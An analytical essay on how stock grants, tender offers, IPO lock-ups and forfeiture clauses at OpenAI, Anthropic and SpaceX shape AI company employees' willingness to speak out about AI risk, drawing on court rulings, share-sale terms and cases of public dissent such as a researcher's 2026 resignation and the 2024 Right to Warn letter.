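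The first ruling concerned Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm whose partnership agreement let it withhold payments from departing partners who competed with it within four years. Six former partners sued for sums from $100,000 to over $5 million, according to Midpage's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024). A lower court found the term unreasonable and awarded them $12.5 million, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award, the law firm Proskauer reported.

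Justice Traynor wrote in *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Brad Ainslie* that Delaware's courts hold freedom of contract in "high—some might say, reverential—regard". The court adopted the "employee choice" doctrine, under which judges do not ask whether such a term is reasonable if the employee left voluntarily. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024) lists the remaining exceptions as unconscionable terms, bad faith and other extraordinary circumstances.

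In December the court extended the doctrine to employees' RSUs. LKQ, a car parts company, had sued Robert Rutledge, a plant manager who earned about $109,000 a year and joined a competitor five days after leaving. LKQ demanded the proceeds of eight years of stock awards, worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. Rutledge had also signed an ordinary non-compete agreement, which a federal appeals court refused to enforce because it was too broad, but much the same restriction survived as a condition on his stock.

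In *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge*, Chief Justice Seitz (2024) held that it made no difference that Rutledge had already received and sold the shares. The court left open a possible exception for a term so long and so financially harsh that an unsophisticated employee has no real choice. A month later, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the ruling in its own *LKQ Corporation v. Robert Rutledge* decision. It found the term enforceable against Rutledge and said the exception would cover only the most extraordinary cases, but left the trial court to decide whether he had broken the agreement.

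Selling shares protects an employee much less if the company can take back the proceeds. In the earlier example, selling $2 million of vested shares lowered the expected cost of dissent from $256,000 to $150,000, assuming the company could not recover the money. If it could, and the chance of that was still 5 percent, her expected cost after the sale would be $250,000, only $6,000 less than if she had not sold.

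### Could the same reasoning cover criticism?

Neither Delaware ruling was about criticism, but a company might write a term that makes a former employee repay her stock proceeds if she publicly criticises the company within a year of leaving. It could then argue that she is still free to speak, and that she agreed to the repayment condition when she accepted the shares.

That argument could succeed in some cases, but there are good reasons to doubt it always would. The law firm Quinn Emanuel describes the Cantor Fitzgerald dispute as a choice between protecting competition and enforcing voluntary contracts, which the two courts resolved differently. A judge might give more weight to the public's interest in hearing about a crime or a danger. The employee choice doctrine also protects terms from review only when the employee leaves voluntarily, so a critic the company had dismissed could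 still ask a judge to decide whether the term was reasonable. Companies also cannot use state contract law to override federal rules that protect reports to the SEC.

The timing of the agreement could also matter. Rutledge accepted LKQ's condition each time he received stock, whereas OpenAI's staff saw the promise to stay silent only when they left. OpenAI would therefore have found it harder to argue that its staff had freely agreed to it.

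A competition term can apply to some critics if a company words it broadly enough. LKQ's agreements covered work for competitors and for any business "prejudicial to or in conflict with the interests" of the company. A company might try to use such wording against a former employee who joined a law firm suing it, or perhaps a campaign group. The courts did not consider that kind of use in Rutledge's case.

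California takes almost the opposite approach to competition. Its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions, such as for people selling a business. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to a pension that a retired employee would lose by working for a competitor. Under California law, an engineer who joined a rival could probably keep shares that she would lose under Delaware law.

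Companies often choose another state's law to govern their agreements. Skype chose New York law, and SpaceX's 2024 option agreement specifies Texas law. California lets most employees who live and work there reject such a choice if the employer made it a condition of employment, unless their own lawyer helped negotiate it. A company could reply that accepting shares was optional and so was not a condition of employment.

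But California's rule on competition protects people's freedom to work, not their freedom to speak. An engineer who would lose shares for criticising her former employer can still practise her profession, so she would need to rely on other laws. Under one of them, separation agreements can't stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, but that would help her little if she wanted to criticise a lawful decision she considered reckless.

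### Narrower terms that would serve the same purposes

A company that wants people to stay can use a longer vesting schedule instead of a right to buy back vested shares at cost. Employees would have as much reason to stay, but they would know from the start how much they would lose by leaving at any point. A company in Zynga's position could make smaller new grants to people in lesser roles, or set performance conditions when it first grants the stock. Managers would lose some flexibility with either approach, but they could not demand shares back from an employee who had displeased them.

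Companies also have a good reason to stop people from profiting from fraud or theft. But if an employee with $2 million of vested shares steals $50,000, a company that buys back her shares for $0 takes 40 times what she stole. A narrower term would let the company recover what she gained and any further loss she caused, after a court or an independent arbitrator had found that she did it. She might sell her shares and spend the money before then, but the company could guard against that by freezing shares worth the disputed amount and letting her sell the rest.

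Trade secrets are harder to protect through lawsuits, because a company cannot undo a disclosure and a former employee may be unable to pay for the damage. The risk of losing shares may deter leaks better. But SpaceX's definition of cause covers any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, and evidence of danger or wrongdoing is often confidential. A company could limit forfeiture to the deliberate disclosure of commercially valuable secrets, such as a design or source code. It could also exempt reports to regulators and good-faith disclosures of serious danger. Some disputes would remain, because the same test results may reveal both a design and its faults.

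A private company may want to keep its shares away from competitors or strangers. A right of first refusal already lets it do this, so it does not need to force a former employee to sell, or to exclude her from a tender offer whose buyers it has approved.

Companies often use severance agreements to settle legal claims, and they can pay for a release of those claims without also requiring silence. A company can sue for defamation if a former employee tells damaging lies, so a ban on disparagement mainly adds protection against criticism that is true or a matter of opinion. Anthropic dropped the ban from its standard agreements, which suggests it thought it could manage without that protection.

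## How have AI developers let staff sell shares?

A company has the most power over its employees' shares when employees can't sell them elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2026, the largest AI developers gave their staff many more chances to sell, first in tender offers and later through stock market listings. The table shows the sum each listing raised before the banks bought any extra shares.

| Event | Price or valuation | Size | Terms for staff |
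|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI tender offer, December 2024 | $210 a share, $157 billion | About $1.5 billion | Up to $10 million each, for equity granted at least two years earlier |
| OpenAI tender offer, October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Up to $30 million each, for shares held at least two years |
| Anthropic tender offer, early 2026 | $350 billion | Less than expected | Many chose to keep their shares |
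| SpaceX listing, June 2026 | $135 a share, $1.77 trillion | $75 billion | Up to 20% of eligible shares after the first quarterly results, more in stages |
| OpenAI buyback, August 2026 | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Open to current and former staff |
| Anthropic listing, November 2026 | $83 a share, about $1.1 trillion | $81 billion | 10% on the first day, 35% after the first results, then pre-set plans |

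### OpenAI's tender offers

OpenAI has held the most share sales. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, cites an estimate by The Information that OpenAI completed at least eight in five years and paid its employees more than $9 billion. The August 2026 buyback then raised the total to about $16 billion.

SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor whose founder had pressed for a larger stake in OpenAI, was the buyer in the company's December 2024 share sale, according to CNBC. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* that roughly 400 current and former employees qualified to sell. OpenAI had more than 2,000 staff at the time, so at least four in five could not sell any shares.

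In this sale, OpenAI applied the equal limits it had promised, so former employees could offer up to $10 million of stock, like everyone else. But OpenAI guaranteed that they could sell only $2 million of it. Eligible holders had about $2 billion of stock, and SoftBank had agreed to buy up to $1.6 billion. If everyone had offered all their stock, the whole $400 million shortfall would have fallen on former employees. One with $10 million to sell might have had to keep $8 million of it, with no assurance of being invited to the next sale.

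In October 2025 OpenAI tripled the limit to $30 million because investors who wanted more shares asked it to, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. About 75 people sold the maximum, for a combined $2.25 billion or so, a third of the total. The other 525 or so sellers received roughly $8 million each on average. *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives an average of almost $11 million, which is probably more than most sellers received. The limit evidently no longer held most people back, but it could fall again if investors lost interest.

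In August 2026 OpenAI bought employees' shares itself, Mint reports, instead of asking investors such as SoftBank or Thrive Capital to buy them. The price matched the valuation from its March funding round, which raised $122 billion. OpenAI could easily afford the $7 billion purchase, but this arrangement makes staff depend on the company for the money as well as for permission to sell. In June it had filed confidentially to list its shares, but later reports suggested it might wait until 2027.

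The two-year rule also limits the benefit of OpenAI's decision to drop its vesting cliff for new hires. Suppose a researcher with a $2 million grant objects to a product release and loses her job after six months. Without a cliff, she has earned about $250,000 of equity instead of nothing. If the rule still applies, she has to wait another 18 months before she can sell any of it, and she will then have lower priority because she is a former employee.

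### Why did Anthropic's staff keep their shares?

Anthropic is younger than OpenAI and has held fewer sales. It first bought back shares in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion, according to Wilson. In its next sale, in early 2026, staff sold less than expected. Whalesbook's *Anthropic Sale Held at $350B Valuation as Employees Keep Shares, Eye IPO* attributes this to the prospect of an IPO and to their confidence in the company, whose revenue was growing quickly.

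Employees who kept their shares did better than those who sold in the tender offer. In May 2026 investors paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). At the same ratio, the tender offer's $350 billion valuation works out at roughly $21 a share, ignoring any new shares issued in between. Someone who sold $1 million of stock in the tender offer therefore gave up shares worth about $3.9 million at the $83 listing price.

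A tender offer lowers the financial risk of dissent only for employees who sell. Those who keep their shares are likely to have the most faith in the company, and they remain as exposed as before. Doubters have more reason to sell, which helps, since they are also more likely to have something to object to. But an employee can think her company is behaving recklessly and still expect its share price to triple. If she keeps her shares, she has a great deal to lose by saying what she thinks.

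### SpaceX and the staff of xAI

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX on 2 February 2026, four months before SpaceX listed. The lock-up at the listing covered SpaceX's current and former employees. It is unclear whether people who had come from xAI received separate terms.

Quartz (2026) reported that eligible SpaceX insiders could first sell up to 20 percent of their shares after the company published its results for April to June. Most insiders could then sell more in stages before the usual 180-day wait ended. Musk had to wait a year, according to Fortune (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* reports that the first release of shares, in August, more than doubled the number of SpaceX shares in public trading.

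Darrow Wealth Management's *SpaceX IPO*, a guide for employees, describes another release that depended on the share price. The stock had to trade at least 30 percent above the offer price ($175.50 or more) on five days out of ten. A condition like this gives staff a shared reason to avoid bad news. If the shares stood at $178 and an employee's disclosure lowered them by 3 percent, they would fall to about $172.70, below the threshold. An employee with 10,000 shares would lose about $53,000 on paper, and the whole workforce might have to wait longer to sell, which colleagues could resent more than the loss.

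SpaceX set aside up to 5 percent of its offering for certain employees and for friends and family of its executives, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Reserves Up to 5% of IPO Stock for Staff and Friends* (2026). Bloomberg also reports that SpaceX exempted the friends and family from the lock-up, so some people who had never worked there could sell sooner than its engineers. SpaceX's *Preliminary Prospectus* (2026) covers about 556 million shares, so the reserved portion was worth up to $3.75 billion at the offer price. If managers can choose which employees receive an allocation, they have one more benefit they can withhold from a critic.

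Several of xAI's co-founders left before SpaceX's listing. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing did not mention their departures after the February deal. As Hirschman would have expected, investors could not tell from the departures alone why people had left.

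### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and expected trading to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The company sold about 956 million shares, and existing holders sold another 23.6 million. Freedom Bunker reports that the seven co-founders sold these 23.6 million shares, at 3.38 million each, and that each received about $280 million. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used their option to buy 147 million more shares, which brought the total to 1.127 billion.

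Other staff could not sell in the offering but could sell up to 10 percent of their shares on the market from the first day. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), which cites the final prospectus, puts the maximum at a total of 315 million shares for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. At $83 a share, those shares would be worth about $26 billion, four times the size of OpenAI's October 2025 sale.

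Mint reports that staff can sell another 35 percent after Anthropic publishes its first results as a listed company. Those results should come early in 2027. The final prospectus also lists releases of 303 million to 353 million shares on 15 December, 5 January, 19 January and 2 February. These are probably of little use to staff. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* describes the December release as being for small investors, with less than 0.5 percent of the company.

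After those two opportunities, most employees can sell only through pre-set Rule 10b5-1 plans. They can adopt a plan only during a five-day window around quarterly results, and many must then wait 60 days, twice the legal minimum for ordinary staff. If Anthropic published its results on 10 February, an engineer could sell her 35 percent within days, but she couldn't make her first sale under a plan until mid-April at the earliest. The lock-up also releases the remaining shares in stages during 2027, so she might need several plans to sell everything.

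The founders' lock-up is longer, lasting until just after the third-quarter 2027 results or until 18 November 2027, whichever comes first, according to Financial Express. They may transfer up to 29 percent of their holdings after the first-quarter results, or by mid-May at the latest. The founders have the most power over Anthropic's decisions, and they will be exposed for longest to the effect of those decisions on the share price. But each founder already has $280 million before tax, so none of them needs the remaining shares to live on.

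Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, closed the first day at roughly $97, about 17 percent above the offer price, and ended the second day at $88.30. An employee with 100,000 vested shares who sold her 10 percent at the opening price would have received $1.1 million. By the end of the second day, her other 90,000 shares would have lost $2.1 million in value since the opening. A further fall of 2.8 percent, the average after a public whistleblowing allegation, would cost her another $223,000, less than a ninth of what she had already lost through ordinary trading.

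Analysts blamed fears of insider selling for the second day's fall, but shares in other AI companies dropped too, and the wider US market had already fallen for six days in a row. MarketWatch notes that nobody could yet tell how many insiders had sold.

### How much is still tied up?

About 96 percent of Anthropic's staff held more than $1 million of shares on its first day of trading, according to estimates from Hill, a platform that tracks private companies' shares. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report, cites these estimates and adds that about 4,400 of SpaceX's 22,000 employees, or 20 percent, became millionaires when it listed. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, said that joining Anthropic early mattered more than seniority. A junior employee hired in 2023 or 2024 will probably end up richer than a senior one hired in early 2026.

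Much of this wealth has not vested. Freedom Bunker counts 1.07 billion unvested stock units, worth about $89 billion at the offer price. That averages nearly $17 million for each of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, although large holdings probably pull the average well above what a typical employee has. Staff also hold options to buy 1.77 billion shares at an average of only $2.91 each, and some of those options may not have vested either.

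The typical Anthropic employee has not been there long enough to vest much. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of the staff have been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If their grants had a one-year cliff, those employees would have had no vested shares to sell on the first day. Without a cliff, someone nine months into a four-year grant of $4 million would have vested $750,000 and could have sold $75,000 of it. That would be enough cash for a few months off work, but the unvested $3.25 million would still depend on keeping the job.

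### Which kind of sale makes dissent cheaper?

The employee in the earlier calculation had $2 million of vested shares and $1.2 million of unvested equity, and speaking up had an expected cost of $256,000. The table applies each company's sale terms to her. It assumes that she sells as much as the terms allow, that the price does not change, and that the chances of dismissal, forfeiture and a price fall stay the same.

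| Sale terms | Vested shares sold | Expected cost of dissent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tender offers, if she has held her equity for less than two years | None | $256,000 |
| OpenAI's tender offers, if all her vested shares qualify | 100% | $150,000 |
| SpaceX after its first quarterly results | 20% | $234,800 |
| Anthropic on the first day | 10% | $245,400 |
| Anthropic after its first results | 45% | $208,300 |

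OpenAI limits sales to a dollar amount per person, while Anthropic and SpaceX limit them to a percentage of each holding. A $30 million limit lets an eligible employee with $2 million in shares sell everything, while an executive with $1 billion can sell only 3 percent. Under Anthropic's 10 percent rule, an employee with $1 million of vested shares could sell $100,000 on the first day, and one with $100 million could sell $10 million. The percentage rule therefore gives the most cash to people who could already afford to dissent.

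Once the lock-up after a listing ends, a critic no longer needs the company's permission to sell her shares. The table leaves out this separate advantage because it holds the probabilities fixed. If a listing lowered her chance of losing her vested shares from 5 percent to 1 percent, her expected cost after Anthropic's first day would be $173,400, not $245,400. Most of the benefit would come from the company's loss of control over her shares, and very little from the cash she had taken. This benefit depends on the terms of her grant, because a listed company could still use a forfeiture clause of the kind Delaware's courts have enforced.

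When a company holds repeated tender offers, it can decide each time who may sell. Suppose an early OpenAI employee had $60 million of vested shares in October 2025 and sold $30 million. She could have retired on the proceeds, but to sell the rest she still had to stay on good enough terms with the company to be invited back. Someone who doubts OpenAI's promise of equal treatment might put off criticism until after the next sale, and then until after the one after that.

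Employees who sell early can also miss later gains. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before adding their own money, 46 percent more than in the October sale. Ignoring any other dilution, $30 million of shares sold in October would have been worth about $44 million five months later. An employee who sells in order to speak freely may therefore give up far more than the expected cost of dissent in the table, though she also avoids the risk of a crash.

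### Pre-set plans and what staff may say

Sales under an existing plan go ahead whatever an employee later discovers, so she can report a serious problem without losing her chance to sell. It is also harder to accuse her of selling because of the problem.

A plan to sell shares on a set date can also give an employee a reason to delay speaking out. Suppose she has arranged to sell $3 million of shares in mid-April and discovers in March that her company has concealed a dangerous fault. If she goes to a journalist at once and the share price falls by 10 percent, she loses $300,000. If she waits until after the sale, she avoids that loss, but the public spends another month unaware of the fault. She could avoid this conflict by selling small amounts on many dates, so that no single sale would be worth waiting for.

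Reuters reported in August that Anthropic was considering these plans for ordinary staff. Mint reported that one purpose is to let executives talk to employees more openly about finances and other sensitive business matters, because staff who cannot change their sales at short notice are less able to trade on what they hear. This openness could strengthen dissent inside the company, since people object more effectively when they know what is going on. It could also weaken public dissent, because employees who have more confidential information find it harder to criticise the company without revealing some of it.

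Insider trading law is aimed at trading, not criticism. An employee who tips off a friend so that the friend can sell shares may break the law, but it does not stop her from reporting wrongdoing to a regulator. People who are unsure what counts as material information may still say less than the law allows, especially in the weeks before financial results are published.

### Will people leave after the listing?

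Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility on the day trading began that many employees would leave. Benson told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic before the listing, and that its rapid growth had surely discouraged others from leaving because they knew what they would miss. If some stayed only for the money, they should start to leave as they receive it. Research on earlier listings also points to more departures, particularly to startups.

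Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was concerned that such large sums could make it harder to retain people committed to the company's mission, according to an Axios report cited in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The question may put off some people who care only about the money, but candidates can easily guess which answer the interviewer wants. They also own no shares at that point, and might answer differently as employees with $10 million of stock.

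Most employees will probably stay for now. They could sell only a tenth of their shares on the first day, the next large release of shares is months away, and the newest employees would forfeit nearly all of their grants by leaving. Anthropic can also make new grants to people it wants to keep. Freedom Bunker reports that the company's prospectus reserves 2.05 billion shares for future awards, almost twice the number of unvested units outstanding.

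By early December 2026 Anthropic's shares had traded for just over two weeks, far too short to test either prediction. The studies of earlier listings followed people for three to five years. A rise in resignations soon after the annual results would be the first useful sign, because many longer-serving employees will by then have been able to sell 45 percent of their shares. It would still be hard to separate the effect of having cash from that of the share price, since a fall in the price could greatly reduce the money employees give up by leaving.

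Who leaves will matter as well as how many. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes tensions between people drawn by the listing and effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and it includes many early supporters of AI safety. If staff who joined out of concern about AI's dangers sell their shares and leave, Anthropic could lose many of its most likely internal critics while its overall turnover remains low.

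## Who has spoken out despite the money?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned ten weeks before the company's listing and warned publicly that AI developers were endangering everyone's lives. None of his Anthropic equity had vested, so he gave up all of it. Other critics have spoken out while still employed, or while holding vested shares they could sell only when the company allowed it. Few have said what they owned, so it is hard to tell how much the money mattered.

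### Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month programme for researchers new to AI, according to the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). A week before he resigned, he switched from pretraining to safety research, but this did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom".

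He announced his departure on X on 8 September, writing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself. He also said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers said so more plainly in private than to the press. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but kept racing because they expected any rival that got there first to be less careful.

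*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets and, in his view, only repeated in public what researchers tell each other.

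The next day he explained his finances in an interview for Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and staff had to stay for six months before any equity vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI.

Coxon has not said how large his Anthropic grant was. For every $1 million of a four-year grant, two more months of work would have secured $125,000 in shares, if the share price stayed the same. He would have completed the required six months in early November, shortly before the listing, and the lock-up would have let him sell a tenth of his vested shares, worth $12,500, on the first day. By resigning in September, he gave up a modest amount he had almost earned and a much larger one that would have taken years to earn. He said the cost barely affected his decision.

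Most people so close to a vesting date would probably have waited. Gong and colleagues found that option holders delayed leaving by three to five months to reach one, and Coxon would have had to wait only two.

### The response from Anthropic and its staff

Anthropic was not hostile to Coxon in public. A spokesperson told CBS News (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*) that the company had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards. Chief executive Dario Amodei said on CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. According to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, Amodei added that Coxon had called Anthropic the most responsible company and was criticising the whole industry's speed. That summary was generous, since Coxon's post said neither company was acting responsibly.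 Coxon did tell Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried that it would have to.

Two senior researchers supported Coxon while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that employees of AI developers were more concerned the more senior they were.

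A third supporter, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as an Anthropic researcher, but according to the Hindustan Times profile he had left in late August for METR, an AI research organisation. He therefore no longer risked dismissal. At OpenAI, Marcus Williams, who monitors the company's AI agents, put the risk of extinction at 70 percent if neither governments nor the companies intervened.

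People outside the two companies were more divided. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Some AI enthusiasts saw a coordinated plot to win regulation that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided on his own to leave and only then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Some of them quickly spread his message, but this is weak evidence of a plot because people usually promote statements they agree with.

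### The Right to Warn letter

Two years earlier, most of the current employees who signed a public warning had hidden their names. On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released most former staff from their promises of silence, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked the companies to make four commitments:

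1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with any "vested economic benefit".
2. To create a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including to the public, as long as people protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against anyone who publishes confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

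The first request would have ruled out OpenAI's threat to cancel vested units, and presumably its threat to exclude people from tender offers, but it does not mention unvested equity. If a company dismissed a critic and her unvested shares lapsed as usual, the company could claim to have kept that promise. She would have to rely on the third request, which is vaguer, or the fourth, which applies only after other channels have failed.

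The signers also conceded that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, employees should use it before making confidential information public.

| Signers | By name | Anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 6 |

Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current ones did. We would expect this if people feared losing their jobs and the equity that depends on them. But the letter does not state how much equity anyone held, and current employees had other reasons to stay anonymous, such as their relations with managers and colleagues. Two former employees also withheld their names, although OpenAI could no longer dismiss them. They may have worried about shares they still held, a new employer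 or legal action.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign the letter by name. Google DeepMind belongs to a listed company, so its staff can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer. But the letter followed a scandal at a different company, which also gave him less reason to fear signing it. His signature is therefore weak evidence about the effect of being able to sell.

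Jacob Hilton, another signer, credited OpenAI for changing its non-disparagement policy. But he warned that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* reports. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was needed. The company had already set up an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included Sam Altman, according to The Decoder. The hotline only partly met the second request, because the signers also wanted a way to reach regulators and an independent body.

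A letter in July 2026 had about a hundred times as many signers as Right to Warn. Nolan counts more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, while Lichtenberg says more than 1,100. They asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so a junior employee who added her name was agreeing with some of the most powerful people in the industry. The request was also much safer for an employee to support, because it was for government action that would apply to competitors too, whereas the Right to Warn signers had asked their own employers to give up means of control over staff.

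### Critics and their equity

The table compares five cases by what each critic had at stake in the company concerned.

| Critic | Position at the time | Equity in that company |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon on Anthropic, 2026 | Resigned after four months | Nothing vested, and he gave up the whole grant |
| Coxon on OpenAI, 2026 | Former employee | Equity of undisclosed value, which he kept |
| Daniel Kokotajlo on OpenAI, 2024 | Former employee who had refused to sign the exit agreement | Vested units worth roughly $1.7 million, which he expected to lose |
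| William Saunders on OpenAI, 2024 | Former employee, after three years' service | Not stated in his Senate testimony |
| Hubinger and Marks on Anthropic, 2026 | Still employed | Not reported by Fortune |

Coxon appears twice because he criticised two companies from different financial positions. He had no Anthropic shares left to lose, but he could have lost money on his OpenAI stake if his criticism had lowered the company's value or led it to exclude him from its share sales.

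Hubinger and Marks risked their jobs and any unvested equity, but their chief executive largely agreed with the view they were supporting. An Anthropic employee who alleged a specific failure by her own managers would be in a weaker position than someone who warned about AI in general.

Some critics may have argued against their own financial interest. Fortune reported that before OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, a group that included former employees urged regulators to stop it because it would remove the non-profit's control over how OpenAI developed advanced AI. The restructuring also converted capped profit units into uncapped ordinary equity. Anyone in the group who still held units was therefore opposing a change that could have made them richer, although the Fortune report does not identify any unit holders.

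No one in these cases is known to have sold all their shares before speaking out, although someone who had done so should have the least to fear. Axios assumes that Google researchers who resigned over safety had already vested their stock, but gives no figures. Former OpenAI employees who sold shares in tender offers may have criticised the company without mentioning the sale. Most Anthropic staff could not sell on the market until 19 November 2026, which is too recent for many cases to have emerged.

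### Does giving up money make a warning more credible?

Coxon's resignation cost him money, and NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* argues that each such sacrifice makes the warning harder to dismiss. Giving up money is evidence of sincerity. Suppose half of the people who issue dramatic warnings are sincere, and a sincere person is five times as likely as an insincere one to give up a large grant. If a critic gives one up, the chance that she is sincere rises from 50 percent to 83 percent. Coxon's sacrifice is therefore evidence that he believes AI could kill everyone, but it isn't evidence that he is right, because sincere people can be wrong.

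It also answers a suspicion particular to AI, that developers exaggerate its dangers because dangerous technology sounds powerful and valuable. Coxon told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He did own shares in OpenAI, however, and at Stanford University on 9 November the political scientist Rob Reich asked whether they hurt his credibility. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from Coxon's answer. Coxon agreed that the stake was "blood money", but said he would donate it only if he thought that would change anything.

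People mocked him for this, and a few days later he promised to give the full value of his shares to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He did not name the organisations. Keeping the promise could cost him a great deal, but he made it after public ridicule, so it is weaker evidence of his motives in September than the equity he had already given up.

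His OpenAI shares did not clearly make him less credible. He wants governments to slow the leading developers down, which would probably reduce OpenAI's value. If so, he was arguing against his own financial interest while he held the shares, whereas a critic who has sold hers loses nothing if her advice is followed. The shares would be a better reason to doubt him if his warnings mainly advertised OpenAI's technology. Owning the shares may also have made it easier for him to give up the Anthropic grant, but Kokotajlo expected to lose most of what his family owned.

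The sacrifice does not explain why so many people noticed. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, before Axios revealed what he had given up. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", his post drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference largely to timing, because public opinion had since turned against data centres, and to people repeating claims they keep hearing. False warnings can spread this way as easily as true ones.

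### How much can someone learn in four months?

The other reading is that Coxon left before he could know much about Anthropic. Whether this matters depends on the claim. He had worked in the industry for three years, mostly at OpenAI, which is long enough to learn what colleagues say in private. Hubinger and Marks confirmed his account of those conversations, and they had no obvious reason to make their employer look reckless. His prediction that competition will force companies to cut corners is a judgement about incentives, which outsiders can also assess.

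His short time at Anthropic is a more serious limit on what he can say about its safety work. He was there for four months and spent only a week of that on safety, so he might not have seen how the company handled a major decision to delay or release a model. For the same reason, his statement that he saw no compromise on safety is weak evidence in Anthropic's favor.

Employees who stay longer can provide evidence that is easier to check. Saunders (2024), who spent three years at OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that for long periods, security flaws would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. OpenAI can dispute or correct this claim, and an investigator can check it in a way that isn't possible for an estimated 10 percent chance of extinction.

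An employee needs time to learn how her company really makes decisions, and while she learns, her shares vest and may grow in value. If the company keeps making new grants, the people who know most about its conduct may also have the most to lose by speaking out.

### The people who stayed silent

Public cases leave out everyone who had a concern and kept quiet, so they can hide the effect of money on dissent. Suppose 400 employees of a company privately think its product is dangerous. Two of the 200 with large unvested grants speak out, as do ten of the 200 with little at stake. Employees with large grants are then only a fifth as likely to speak out. But newspapers would write about the two who gave up fortunes, and readers might conclude that money does not silence people.

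Counting critics would not show whether equity affects who speaks out unless we also knew how many of their colleagues had similar lengths of service and vested equity. Anthropic has so many recent hires that it is unsurprising to find a critic there with short service and little or no vested equity, even if equity has no effect.

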